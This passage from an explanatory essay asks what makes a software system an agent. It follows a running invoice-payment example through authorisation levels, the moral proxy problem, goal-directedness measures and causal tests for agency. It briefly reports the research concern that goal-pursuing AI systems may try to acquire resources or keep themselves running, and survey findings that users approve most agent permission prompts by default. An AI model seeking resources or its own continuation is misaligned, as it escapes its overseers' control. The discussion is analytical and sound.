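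The commission example also exposes a weakness in the distinction. Agentiality covers both permission and loyalty, and the system in the example has permission but is not fully loyal. Reisman and Whitt add competence by defining agentiality as being authorised to "ably represent" the user. Placing a system on a single scale that measures all three is hard. Whitt also campaigns for personal AI systems that owe such duties to their users, so the definition partly describes what agents ought to be. Whitt counts assistants such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot among the likely double agents, though their makers sell them as working for the user.

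### Five roles for the user

A manager who has authorised a system still has to decide how closely to supervise it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng and colleagues (2025) classify agents by the role that remains for the user. They define autonomy as how far the designers intend an agent to operate without the user's involvement. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, handling the same request for a research report at five levels of autonomy.

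| Level | User's role | What the user does | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, makes the decisions and calls for help | The user does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises documents on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading |
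| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences, and can ask for changes | The agent does the work and asks which topics to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves problems the agent can't | The agent chooses a format and asks only for confirmation |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent delivers a finished report |

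Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator, despite its name, at the collaborator level, and the coding system Devin at the approver level.

Scales like this predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles to rate the risk of a company's own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised to control undersea equipment remotely. But the labels are not standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, also includes a scale on which the AI is the consultant and a person asks it for advice.

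Feng and colleagues argue that a more capable agent isn't necessarily more autonomous, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator may process figures in the background all day without anyone watching. It has more autonomy than an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback, though it can do far less.

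This seems right about what developers can choose, though capability limits which choices are sensible, since an unattended agent that fails at its job is of little use. Feng and colleagues accept that capability can influence autonomy, and the test they propose depends on it. An evaluator first runs the agent without help from a user, then gradually adds help until the agent succeeds often enough. The least help it needs to reach that point determines its level. By this test, an agent that never consults anyone but often fails would score below level 5, although it is highly autonomous by their definition. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much its designers allow.

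### Build C under two approval rules

Build C shows how a developer can change the level without changing the model. Suppose the first version of an approval rule in the harness requires the clerk to approve any payment over £1,000 and answer any question the model can't settle. Build C still deals with the printing firm's letter by itself, but the harness holds its request for the £1,240 payment until the clerk approves it. The clerk is an approver, so the system is at level 4.

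In the second version, the harness lets every payment through without the clerk's approval and answers any question from the model with an automatic message that nobody is available. The clerk can still read the log and shut the system down, so this version is at level 5. Removing the £1,000 limit alone would not have been enough, because a system that can ask its user for help isn't at level 5.

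Both versions use the same model, tools and instruction, and they read letters equally well. Willison's definition counts both as agents. They differ in how much of the company's money the system can spend before a person checks.

An approval rule may also mean less in practice than on paper, since someone who approves everything is formally an approver but has little more influence than an observer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6 percent said they approved requests by default, and 33.6 percent had become less careful over time. They also cite a report that users of Anthropic's Claude Code approve 93 percent of its permission prompts. That figure could mean that most requests are reasonable, but they also describe an experiment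 in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

### Whose agent is it?

Even an honest vendor that earns no commission has to decide how build C will behave for thousands of customers. IBM's design already allowed for instructions from several sources, which may conflict. The software could come with default rules, a company's administrators could add company policies, and users could add their own preferences.

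Philosophers call one version of this the moral proxy problem. A system that makes decisions in people's place acts as a proxy either for each user or for the developer or regulator who sets its policy across all users. The choice affects which risks the system should take.

Suppose a supplier has overcharged a customer by £100 and offers £40 to settle. Build C can accept the offer or dispute the bill, with an even chance of recovering £100 or nothing. Disputing recovers £50 on average, but a user with only one such bill may reasonably prefer the certain £40.

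The developer is choosing a rule for, say, 10,000 independent disputes. Each dispute ends £50 above or below its average, so its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is £50. The standard deviation of the average over all of them is

50 / √10,000 = 0.5

The average recovery will therefore almost certainly be between £48 and £52. Settling every case gives an average of £40, twenty standard deviations below the expected £50. A developer who cares only about the total would give up about £100,000 by settling.

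However, no user receives the average. About 5,000 of them will recover nothing, and the developer's rule does not improve anyone's odds. Users may also prefer the £40 because the first £40 would do them more good than the next £60. If so, a developer who adds up users' benefit instead of pounds may also settle. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of the money, settling is worth about 6.3 to each user and disputing only 5.

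The conflict is harder to avoid when every unit counts equally. Suppose a rescue service can either save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and it seems wrong to call them irrational. But over a hundred independent emergencies, the gamble saves 150 people on average, with less than one chance in a thousand of saving fewer than 100. Whoever sets the policy for all hundred therefore has a strong reason to gamble each time.

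This argument holds only if the cases are independent. If all 10,000 disputes depend on the same contract clause, one ruling could decide them all, and the average would be either £100 or nothing. Systems that share a model may also share its mistakes. Some users are in much the same position as the developer. A company with 300 independent disputes a year can expect an average close to £50, so it has less reason to settle each one.

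One argument for putting the user first is that people reasonably disagree about risk, and a vendor has no obvious right to decide for them. The vendor could let users choose their own level of risk. But the developer controls all the cases at once and can foresee that cautious settings would produce a worse total, which in the rescue example means more deaths. Legal responsibility for the result is a separate question. OpenAI's phrase "on behalf of the user" implies that the system stands in for the user, though the company that writes the system's default rules may be making many of the decisions.

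### What users take an agent to be

Few studies have asked people directly which systems they would call agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) began by collecting 102 consumer products marketed as agents. Their advertised uses fell into three broad groups: operating other software for the user, creating things such as slides and websites, and providing research or advice. The study included products that might have none of the properties researchers expect of an agent, because ordinary users may not know the difference.

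Shome and colleagues then watched 31 people use Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent. Most participants used chatbots often, but all were new to agents. Each had an hour to do two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. Participants generally completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and were impressed. But the agents' abilities often didn't match what people expected. The agents also relied on users' trust before giving them reason for it, communicated too much and didn't adapt to different ways of working together. People might make similar complaints about a new human assistant, which suggests that participants judged the agents partly as something to delegate to. However, the study didn't compare agents with ordinary software, so it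 can't show that the word "agent" caused those expectations.

Salerno and colleagues provide better evidence on what people will delegate. In their survey, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant permission when an agent would only read files, while 61.7 percent would never let it see sensitive data. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. These respondents judged each action separately, which is hard to reflect in a scheme that gives a whole system one level. Build C could be at level 5 when it looks up orders and at level 4 when it makes payments. The respondents were software practitioners, and 73.0 percent believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, so other users may set different limits.

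*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 200 American adults without a technical focus. Before answering, they read a definition of "AI agent" and saw pictures of chatbots and robots. This gave everyone a common starting point, but the answers therefore can't show what people would have called an agent unprompted.

*A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that users help to configure, found that knowing how a companion worked did not stop people from experiencing it as independent. One participant, whose companion woke on a schedule and then searched a school's website, distinguished the timer from what the companion chose to do next. Another valued an independent personality while accepting that it "may be simulated". These findings may not apply to other kinds of system, because people who form relationships with AI companions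 may see them very differently from how a clerk sees accounting software.

### Can a fixed script be an agent?

Build A also starts on a timer, and it pays the company's bills while the staff are asleep. It appears to qualify as an agent if acting on someone's behalf is enough.

IBM might have agreed, because it allowed an agent's goals to take the form of a simple script that runs in response to an event, and build A is not much simpler than the newsgroup reader. But IBM also required a minimum level of capability, and build A is somewhere near that minimum. IBM drew it as a line on a diagram without saying how to measure it.

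Requiring independence doesn't exclude the script either. Build A pays without anyone's approval, so it needs less supervision than the version of build C that waits for the clerk. Feng and colleagues exclude the script only because they require an agent to contain at least one AI model, and OpenAI's developer page likewise specifies a language model. A definition with this condition is no longer based purely on what people can delegate to an agent.

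A better reply uses Croft's word "discretionary". A standing order at a bank pays the rent on a tenant's behalf, but the tenant has already decided the amount, the date and the recipient. Delegating in a fuller sense means handing over an aim and leaving some of the decisions to someone else. The finance manager can test for this without reading any code, by giving each build the printing firm's letter and telling it to sort out the problem. Builds A and B leave the problem to the clerk, while build C solves it.

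This test and LangChain's definition usually agree, but they would differ on a fixed script that handled missing order numbers, disputes and every other problem the company's suppliers ever caused. The script would not be an agent under LangChain's definition, but it would be one on the delegation view, because the manager could give it the same job as build C and get the same work done.

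## Purpose-based definitions: a system that pursues a goal

Many researchers define an agent as a system that pursues a goal, whatever it consists of and whoever benefits. They would call a fox stalking a rabbit an agent because it is trying to catch the rabbit. The fox doesn't meet the developers' definitions, because it contains no language model, or the users', because it doesn't act on anyone's behalf. Maes's definition already included goals, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) finds the same core idea in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems, where agency is roughly a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal.

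The best argument for this view is that knowing a system's goal lets us predict what it will do when something gets in its way. If the printing firm's email address stops working, a system that is trying to get valid invoices paid will look for another address or ask the clerk, while one that only runs through its steps will stop. That prediction doesn't depend on what the system is built from. It would also hold after the delegation ends, since a system that its owner forgot to switch off may keep pursuing its goal.

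Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, add a reason from AI safety. A system that competently pursues a goal can do harm in situations its designers didn't anticipate, and systems with quite different goals may all try to acquire resources or keep themselves running. Kenton and colleagues contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a purpose-made plug would, but only by accident, so a purpose-based definition has to exclude it while including the firm.

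### Three things "purpose" can mean

Someone who says that a system has a purpose may mean that its maker designed it for one, that someone uses it for one, or that it has a goal of its own. Any of these can be true without the others.

| | Designed for a purpose | Serves someone's purpose | Has a goal of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calculator nobody has bought | Yes | No | No |
| A rock used to hammer in tent pegs | No | Yes | No |
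| A fox stalking a rabbit | No | No | Yes |
| A hired bookkeeper | No | Yes | Yes |
| Builds A, B and C | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

A vendor who calls build A "goal-driven" is right if the phrase means that a programmer wrote it to get invoices paid, but a buyer may take the phrase to mean that build A is more like the bookkeeper.

### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, based their definition of an agent on serving a purpose. They wrote it in Z, a language for specifying software with elementary set theory, and arranged everything in three nested classes:

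- an object has a set of attributes, which are its perceivable features, and a set of actions it is capable of;
- an agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to achieve in the environment;
- an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can produce goals.

Luck and d'Inverno count an object as an agent when it serves someone's goal, even if it has no goal of its own. A cup that someone fills with coffee is that person's agent for storing it. Turned upside down on a stack of papers, the cup is an agent for holding them down. If it sits on a table serving nobody, it is only an object. They also imagine a half-full cup of lemon tea in a café. A waiter who thinks the customer is still drinking it will see an agent and leave it, while one who thinks it belongs to nobody will see an object and may clear it away.

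This is close to the delegation view. Luck and d'Inverno criticised Wooldridge and Jennings for quoting a dictionary's entry for "agent" without the sense of acting for another. But their own class of agents includes cups, which need no authority and make no decisions, so it is far larger than any user's. It also includes all three builds of the invoice system and the folder where build A puts doubtful invoices. The definition gives a name to useful things, which is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish build C from the folder.

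Luck and d'Inverno use motivation to distinguish autonomous agents from other agents. Agents can get goals from one another, but the chain has to start somewhere, and they start it with autonomous agents, which generate their own goals from their motivations. Greed, for example, is a motivation and not a goal, because it describes no particular state of the world, but it may lead someone to adopt the goal of robbing a bank. They also describe a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it adopts the goal of recharging when its power runs low and the goal of pausing when it is about to overheat. They consider this robot autonomous because nobody imposed those goals on it. Ordinary programs have goals that people ascribe to them but no motivations, so they are agents but not autonomous agents, as their programmers are.

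It is hard to say how independent the robot is. Its "achievement" is fitting tyres to cars, a goal that somebody at the factory presumably chose. An engineer could likewise tell build C to keep suppliers content and never pay twice, and let it decide what to do about each letter. If the robot is autonomous, that version of build C might well be too. Luck and d'Inverno left open how motivations generate goals, and without that explanation it is difficult to distinguish a system that creates a goal from one that works out the next step towards a goal it was given.

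### A goal of the system's own

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) require much more of an agent. They name three conditions (individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity) and add adaptive regulation in their full definition. Abel and colleagues treat these as four separate conditions and argue that each depends on choices an observer makes.

Individuality means the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If an agent always needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell needs no observer to draw its boundary because its own chemistry builds and repairs its membrane.

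The system must also be the source of its action, a condition Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They compare a person who dives off a cliff with one who falls. Except for a split second, gravity and air resistance affect both bodies in much the same way, but only the diver acts. Energy use doesn't always distinguish acting from being moved, since a gliding bird spends very little. They therefore require only that the system sometimes changes the conditions of its interaction with the environment, as the diver does by jumping and the bird does by moving its wings slightly.

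Norms, or standards of success and failure, distinguish such changes from mere activity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they aren't actions, because the person has no standard by which they succeed or fail. A bacterium can fail to reach food, but a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the standard must come from the system itself, so an observer's opinion that it is doing well isn't enough. The simplest organisms have such a standard because they are fragile and fall apart unless they do certain things.

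Adaptivity connects the conditions. When the system changes how it interacts with its environment, the change must help maintain the processes that make up the system. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all the conditions, but a kitten warming up against its mother doesn't. The warmth is good for the kitten by its own standard, but the mother is the one acting.

None of the three builds is an agent under this definition. If build C fails to pay the right supplier, it fails by the company's standard, not its own. Its payments don't keep it running either, because it depends on electricity and a software contract that it does nothing to secure. Barandiaran and colleagues don't reserve agency for living things. They allow that networks of other processes, such as habits, could sustain themselves in a similar way. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still grounds agency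 in self-maintaining systems, in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

This definition gives a principled answer to whose goal it is. But it closely ties having a goal to keeping oneself going, and the two seem separable in machines. A system with no stake in its own survival could still chase a payment for weeks, despite dead email addresses and unhelpful replies. That system isn't an agent under this definition, though the finance manager would want a word for it.

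### Any behaviour fits some goal

If a goal doesn't have to come from the system's own needs, it is too easy to find one. Wooldridge and Jennings showed this in their 1994 survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, using a transistor, which is essentially a tiny electronic switch. A transistor operates by itself, so it counts as autonomous. Rationality, they note, often means maximising some measure of performance, and a transistor does extremely well if the measure is how reliably it switches when its input changes. One can therefore consistently describe it as an autonomous rational agent.

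Reinforcement learning has a mathematical version of the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a researcher observes a system's behaviour and tries to work out which reward it is maximising. Write *R*₀, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and γ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy π is the expected total

V(π) = E[*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …]

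Now suppose the reward is zero in every situation, whatever the system does. Then V(π) = 0 for every policy. Since no policy scores higher than any other, all of them are optimal, including build C's, the fox's and one that acts at random. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the zero reward as silly but always a possible solution. Abel and colleagues trace the point to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell and to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

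Banning the zero reward doesn't help much, because a reward can instead give one point each time the system does what build A's script prescribes, and nothing otherwise. Build A then maximises its reward perfectly, and any system that departs from the script does worse. Likewise, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees seems to have that temperature as its goal. Abel and colleagues even give the example of a rock whose goal is to convince all observers that it is a rock.

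Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that even perfect information about optimal behaviour fails to identify the reward, so more data of the same kind won't settle the matter. Their solution applies to problems with entropy regularisation, where the system also gains something by keeping its choices partly random. A researcher must observe behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough. This method assumes that there is a reward to find, so it can't show that a system has a goal. But it suggests that watching a system in changed circumstances reveals more than watching it for longer in the same ones.

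### Dennett's reply: goals have to earn their keep

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that saying a system has goals is justified when the intentional stance predicts or explains its behavior better than the alternatives. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that the system has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. The alternatives are the physical stance (predicting behavior from the system's material properties) and the design stance (predicting behavior from how the system is supposed to function).

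The zero reward fails this test because it makes every action equally good and so predicts none of them. The reward for following build A's script predicts build A perfectly, but only because it contains the script, which anyone could have used directly. Attributing wishes to the transistor adds as little as attributing them to Shoham's light switch.

The printing firm's letter with no order number shows that the test can count against a system as well as for it. Suppose an observer assumes that each build wants valid invoices paid, and so predicts that it will ask the printer for the missing number. This is a good guess for build C. The design stance is little help there, because knowing that the harness runs whatever tool the model requests doesn't tell the observer which tool that will be. The guess is wrong for build A, which will put the letter in the clerk's folder, as its script prescribes.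 Assuming a goal in that case misleads the observer into expecting initiative that the system doesn't have.

One difficulty is that the usefulness of attributing goals to a system depends on who is predicting its behavior. A child might need to attribute a goal to a thermostat to predict what it will do, but an engineer wouldn't. Technical knowledge doesn't always remove the need to talk about goals. Wooldridge and Jennings point out that it is hardly practical to use a complete technical description of a computer to explain why a menu appears after a mouse click. But if interpretability researchers learned to read a language model's internal calculations quickly, build C might stop being an agent for them even though it still paid invoices exactly as before.

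In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a formal version of Dennett's idea, in which an agent is a system whose behaviour one can describe more briefly by stating an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that a single yes-or-no choice is already as short as any description of it. They also object that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour. A rock that blocks a pipe by accident does exactly what an object trying to stop the water would do, so it may count as an agent under this method.

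### The causal test

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm is an agent by this definition because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe got wider.

The paper's main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

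The method begins with a choice of variables. Here there are three: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each also has a mechanism behind it, which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism behind the position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism behind getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's own decision rule. In words, the diagram looks like this:

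```
Events in one trial:
    choice  -->  position  -->  cheese or no cheese

The mechanism behind each event:
    decision rule     -->  choice
    ice               -->  position
    cheese placement  -->  cheese or no cheese

What the experiments reveal:
    ice               -->  decision rule
    cheese placement  -->  decision rule
```

The arrows at the bottom are the evidence of agency, and an experimenter finds them by changing one mechanism at a time. At the start, going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability

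0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. The experimenter then moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The mouse has to be able to find this out, for instance because the change stays in place over many trials. Going right now succeeds with probability 0.30 and going left with 0.70, and the mouse changes its rule. Next the experimenter puts the cheese back and makes the ice so bad that the mouse reaches its intended square only a quarter of the time. The odds reverse again, and the mouse should now set off to the left in order to slip to the right.

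Two further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter disconnects the choice from everything that follows it, the mouse also stops adapting to the placement of the cheese, so it had been adapting for the sake of its choice's consequences. The procedure uses these results to label the choice a decision and the cheese its goal, without anyone having to specify in advance that the mouse was an agent or what it wanted. Kenton and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the procedure always recovers the correct diagram.

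This rules out the transistor and the zero reward more firmly than Dennett's test does. A transistor switches the same way whether it is wired to a lamp or an alarm. A reward of zero gives no reason to change policy when the effects of an action change, so it can't explain the mouse's behavior.

### The thermostat and its designers

Franklin and Graesser's test counts the thermostat as an agent, but the causal test does not, because the thermostat doesn't adapt when the effect of its actions changes. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder.

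However, the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the heater, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. Training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't because nothing in it changes after training. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

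The result is a fairly exact account of what it means to design something for a purpose. An experiment can reveal that purpose only if the system being tested includes the designers. If the goal belonged to the device alone, the experiment would reveal it without them.

### Swapping "approve" and "reject"

Suppose the company's payment software has a function called "approve", which releases an invoice for payment, and another called "reject", which sends it back to the supplier. All three builds use both functions. The company then swaps what the two functions do. It also sends a notice to the mailbox, adds the notice to the text that build B's model receives with each letter, and puts it in build C's tool descriptions.

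Build A finds an invoice that matches an order and approves it, and the invoice goes back to a confused supplier. The notice ends up in the clerk's folder because it isn't on the standard form. Build B makes the same mistake. Its model can read the notice and might explain it well if asked, but its job is to return a supplier, an order number and an amount, and the script then calls "approve".

Build C will probably request "reject" for valid invoices, or ask the clerk whether the notice is genuine. This prediction would need to be tested, for example by running the same hundred invoices before and after the swap. A careful tester would also leave out the notice in some runs, so that the only sign of the change was a tool result reading "returned to supplier". In other runs, neither function would do anything, and the model would be told so. If it still changed its choices when the company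 began to owe different suppliers, it would be responding to the wording of its instructions rather than to the effects of its requests.

Builds A and B pass if the system under test includes their programmers, who would read the notice and rewrite the script by lunchtime.

Build C's favourable result is open to an objection. Paying invoices doesn't change the numbers inside its language model, so in that respect it is as fixed as any finished policy. One could say that only the text changed, not build C's rule for turning text into requests. But people also respond to a memo by reading it, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because they can easily be told in ordinary language that their actions will have new consequences. If a notice counts as informing the clerk, it seems fair to count it as informing build C.

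Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turned the causal definition into three conditions. A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They judged that a thermostat meets only the first condition. In their view, a language model adapts by using its context, but it represents outcomes only through correlations between prompts and responses, whereas a human can imagine what would have happened otherwise. This assessment covers the model alone, and they expect tools to improve its representation of outcomes by returning observations. In build C, the message "returned to supplier" is such an observation.

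Miehling and colleagues also say that this kind of agency is autonomy in means, not in ends. Build C can pass the causal test with a goal that its operator typed in that morning. Passing shows that Build C, unlike the coffee cup, pursues the goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is Build C's own in the sense that Barandiaran and colleagues require.

### What the causal test can't do

The procedure's result depends on which variables the modeller has chosen beforehand. If the modeller leaves out the agent's actual goal, the procedure will label the nearest step towards it as the goal. For example, if a model of build C recorded payments but not whether the company owed the money, the procedure would label making payments as the goal.

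The number of agents in a system can depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system made up of an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model has two agents, an actor that follows advice and a critic that tries to give accurate advice. A coarser model has a single agent that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

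The procedure has the opposite problem with agents that share a goal. It groups decisions by the outcome they serve, so when a human and a robot have the same goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. If the clerk and build C share the goal of getting the right suppliers paid, it would treat them as one agent too. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this error and leave it for future work.

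Their proof also assumes that agents choose the best action in every situation, which real systems don't always do. Without such assumptions, the procedure may find agents that aren't there. If build C adapted to the swapped functions on 80 invoices out of 100, for example, the proof would no longer guarantee a correct diagram. A failure to adapt is also ambiguous, because a clerk who never saw the notice would keep pressing "approve" too. Before concluding that a system has no goal, the tester has to make sure that it received the information and could understand it.

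### Measuring how hard a model tries

Since 2025 researchers have tried to put numbers on goal-directedness in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Earlier measures, they argue, often confuse this with success at the task. A weak model that does its best may fail, and a strong one may succeed without trying very hard. Their measure is

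GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

where each result is an average over many runs. A score of 1 means that the model used everything it had, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

Finding out what a model could have done is the difficult part. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are 5 to 10 centimetres high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, typically around a tenth of the height. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues use its errors in that test to simulate the towers it would build if it measured as carefully in the tower task. Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 17 and the model's actual ones 16. Its score is (16 − 15) /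 (17 − 15), or 0.5.

They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and subtask and 10,000 simulations for each setting. The other tasks included splitting blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and then building the towers while 20 percent of actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted the work. Most models were not fully goal-directed, even though the tasks behind these scores involved at most five blocks. They often took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the model and not just one puzzle.

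Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these tended to invent the environment's replies, and they excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps. These unfinished runs came mainly from smaller models, and excluding them may have inflated those models' scores if some of the runs failed because the model lacked persistence.

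The measure also rests on the assumption that the model has a goal, and it estimates how much effort the model puts into that goal. Build A would presumably score close to 1, because it reads, compares and pays as well in the full job as it does when each step is tested separately. It always works at full capability, so a high score can't distinguish an agent from a script. The score becomes informative once there is some other reason to think the system could have tried less hard.

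Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They criticise, among others, a measure by MacDermott and colleagues that scores a system by how well one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising a particular goal. They point out that in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one wandering about. If a black hole replaces the cheese and every path ends in it, random movement is again a perfect strategy. These cases show that a system's behaviour in one environment may reveal nothing about its goals. However, an experimenter can usually change the environment, and putting cheese in the maze would show fairly quickly which mouse wants it.

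Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise a method that uses models' internal activity. Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on this activity to recognise models trained with sparse feedback, on the theory that sparse feedback goes with goal-directedness. This avoids having to infer everything from behaviour, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that, like the behavioural measures, it leaves unclear how finely to specify a goal. A mouse, for example, may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not mind waiting until tomorrow.

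The same question arises for build C, where money could be lost depending on the answer. Its goal may be to pay valid invoices, to pay invoices that look valid to the clerk, or to reach a state where it can write a closing report. On an ordinary day, all three goals lead to the same payments. A tester could separate them with a forged invoice that would fool the clerk but not the model, and then think of a fourth goal that also fits the new results. Each experiment rules out some possible goals but never leaves exactly one.

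## How the same system looks to its user and to its designer

A tester who sends build C a forged invoice sees only what goes in and what comes out. The engineer who built it can also look inside, and may reach a different conclusion about whether it is an agent. Floridi and Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that both conclusions can be correct. In their view, whether a system is an agent depends on which of its features are being observed, so anyone asking the question must first specify those features.

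In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Floridi and Sanders asked whether software can be a source of good and evil. They hoped to answer without first settling whether it has free will or a mind.

### Choosing what to observe

Floridi's *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test* formally defines the three terms the method rests on. A typed variable is a name and the set of values it can take. An observable is a typed variable plus a statement of the feature it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

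A driver looking at a traffic light needs one observable, colour, whose values are red, amber and green. A manufacturer needs the wavelength of the light, which is a number. The two levels are connected because each colour covers a band of wavelengths. Floridi calls the manufacturer's more detailed level lower, or more concrete, and the driver's level higher, or more abstract. For build C, the clerk's level might contain the incoming invoices, the outgoing payments and the questions the system asks. An engineer's level would add the history, the tool descriptions and the model.

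Leaving observables out can make an orderly system look random. Floridi imagines someone who watches a game of chess but sees only each piece's column, not its row. A rook that moves up its column seems to stand still, and captures happen for no visible reason, even though the players are following the ordinary rules.

### The three criteria

At a given level, a system's state is the set of values its observables have at a particular moment. A transition is a change from one state to another, and transition rules determine which changes can happen and how likely each one is. Floridi and Sanders use these terms to define three criteria:

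- interactivity: the system responds to a stimulus by changing state;
- autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus;
- adaptability: it can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

A system that meets all three criteria at some level is an agent at that level. Autonomy here depends on whether the observer can see a cause for a change in the system, not on how closely anyone supervises it. For example, if someone records a car's speed but not its pedals or fuel, the car appears to accelerate by itself.

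At the clerk's level, build A is interactive because a valid invoice leads to a payment. It is also autonomous because it starts work every night with nothing to prompt it. If the clerk adds the time of day to her observables, two o'clock becomes a stimulus and build A is no longer autonomous. Build A isn't adaptable at either level because it makes the same comparison every night. Build B isn't adaptable either, so neither is an agent.

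Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, applies the three criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability to a range of things filmed for thirty seconds. A rock meets none of them, a pendulum is only autonomous, a mill is only interactive, and a person meets all three. The thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser reluctantly accepted as an agent, is interactive and adaptable but not autonomous. These results hold only for what that camera records in those thirty seconds. Over a long enough period, the rock erodes and so interacts with its surroundings.

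A system can start to count as an agent, and then stop, as an observer takes more information into account. Floridi's example is SmartPaint, whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. Someone who measures only those properties sees them change for no apparent reason, so the paint counts only as autonomous. Someone who also measures the vibrations sees the paint adapting to them, so Floridi counts it as an agent. Someone who also knows how the paint works can see that the vibrations directly determine each change, so the paint no longer counts as an agent.

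### The matchbox machine

The main example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads. It learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) without a computer. It has a matchbox for each of the 304 positions it can face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. On the machine's turn, its operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and makes the move it stands for.

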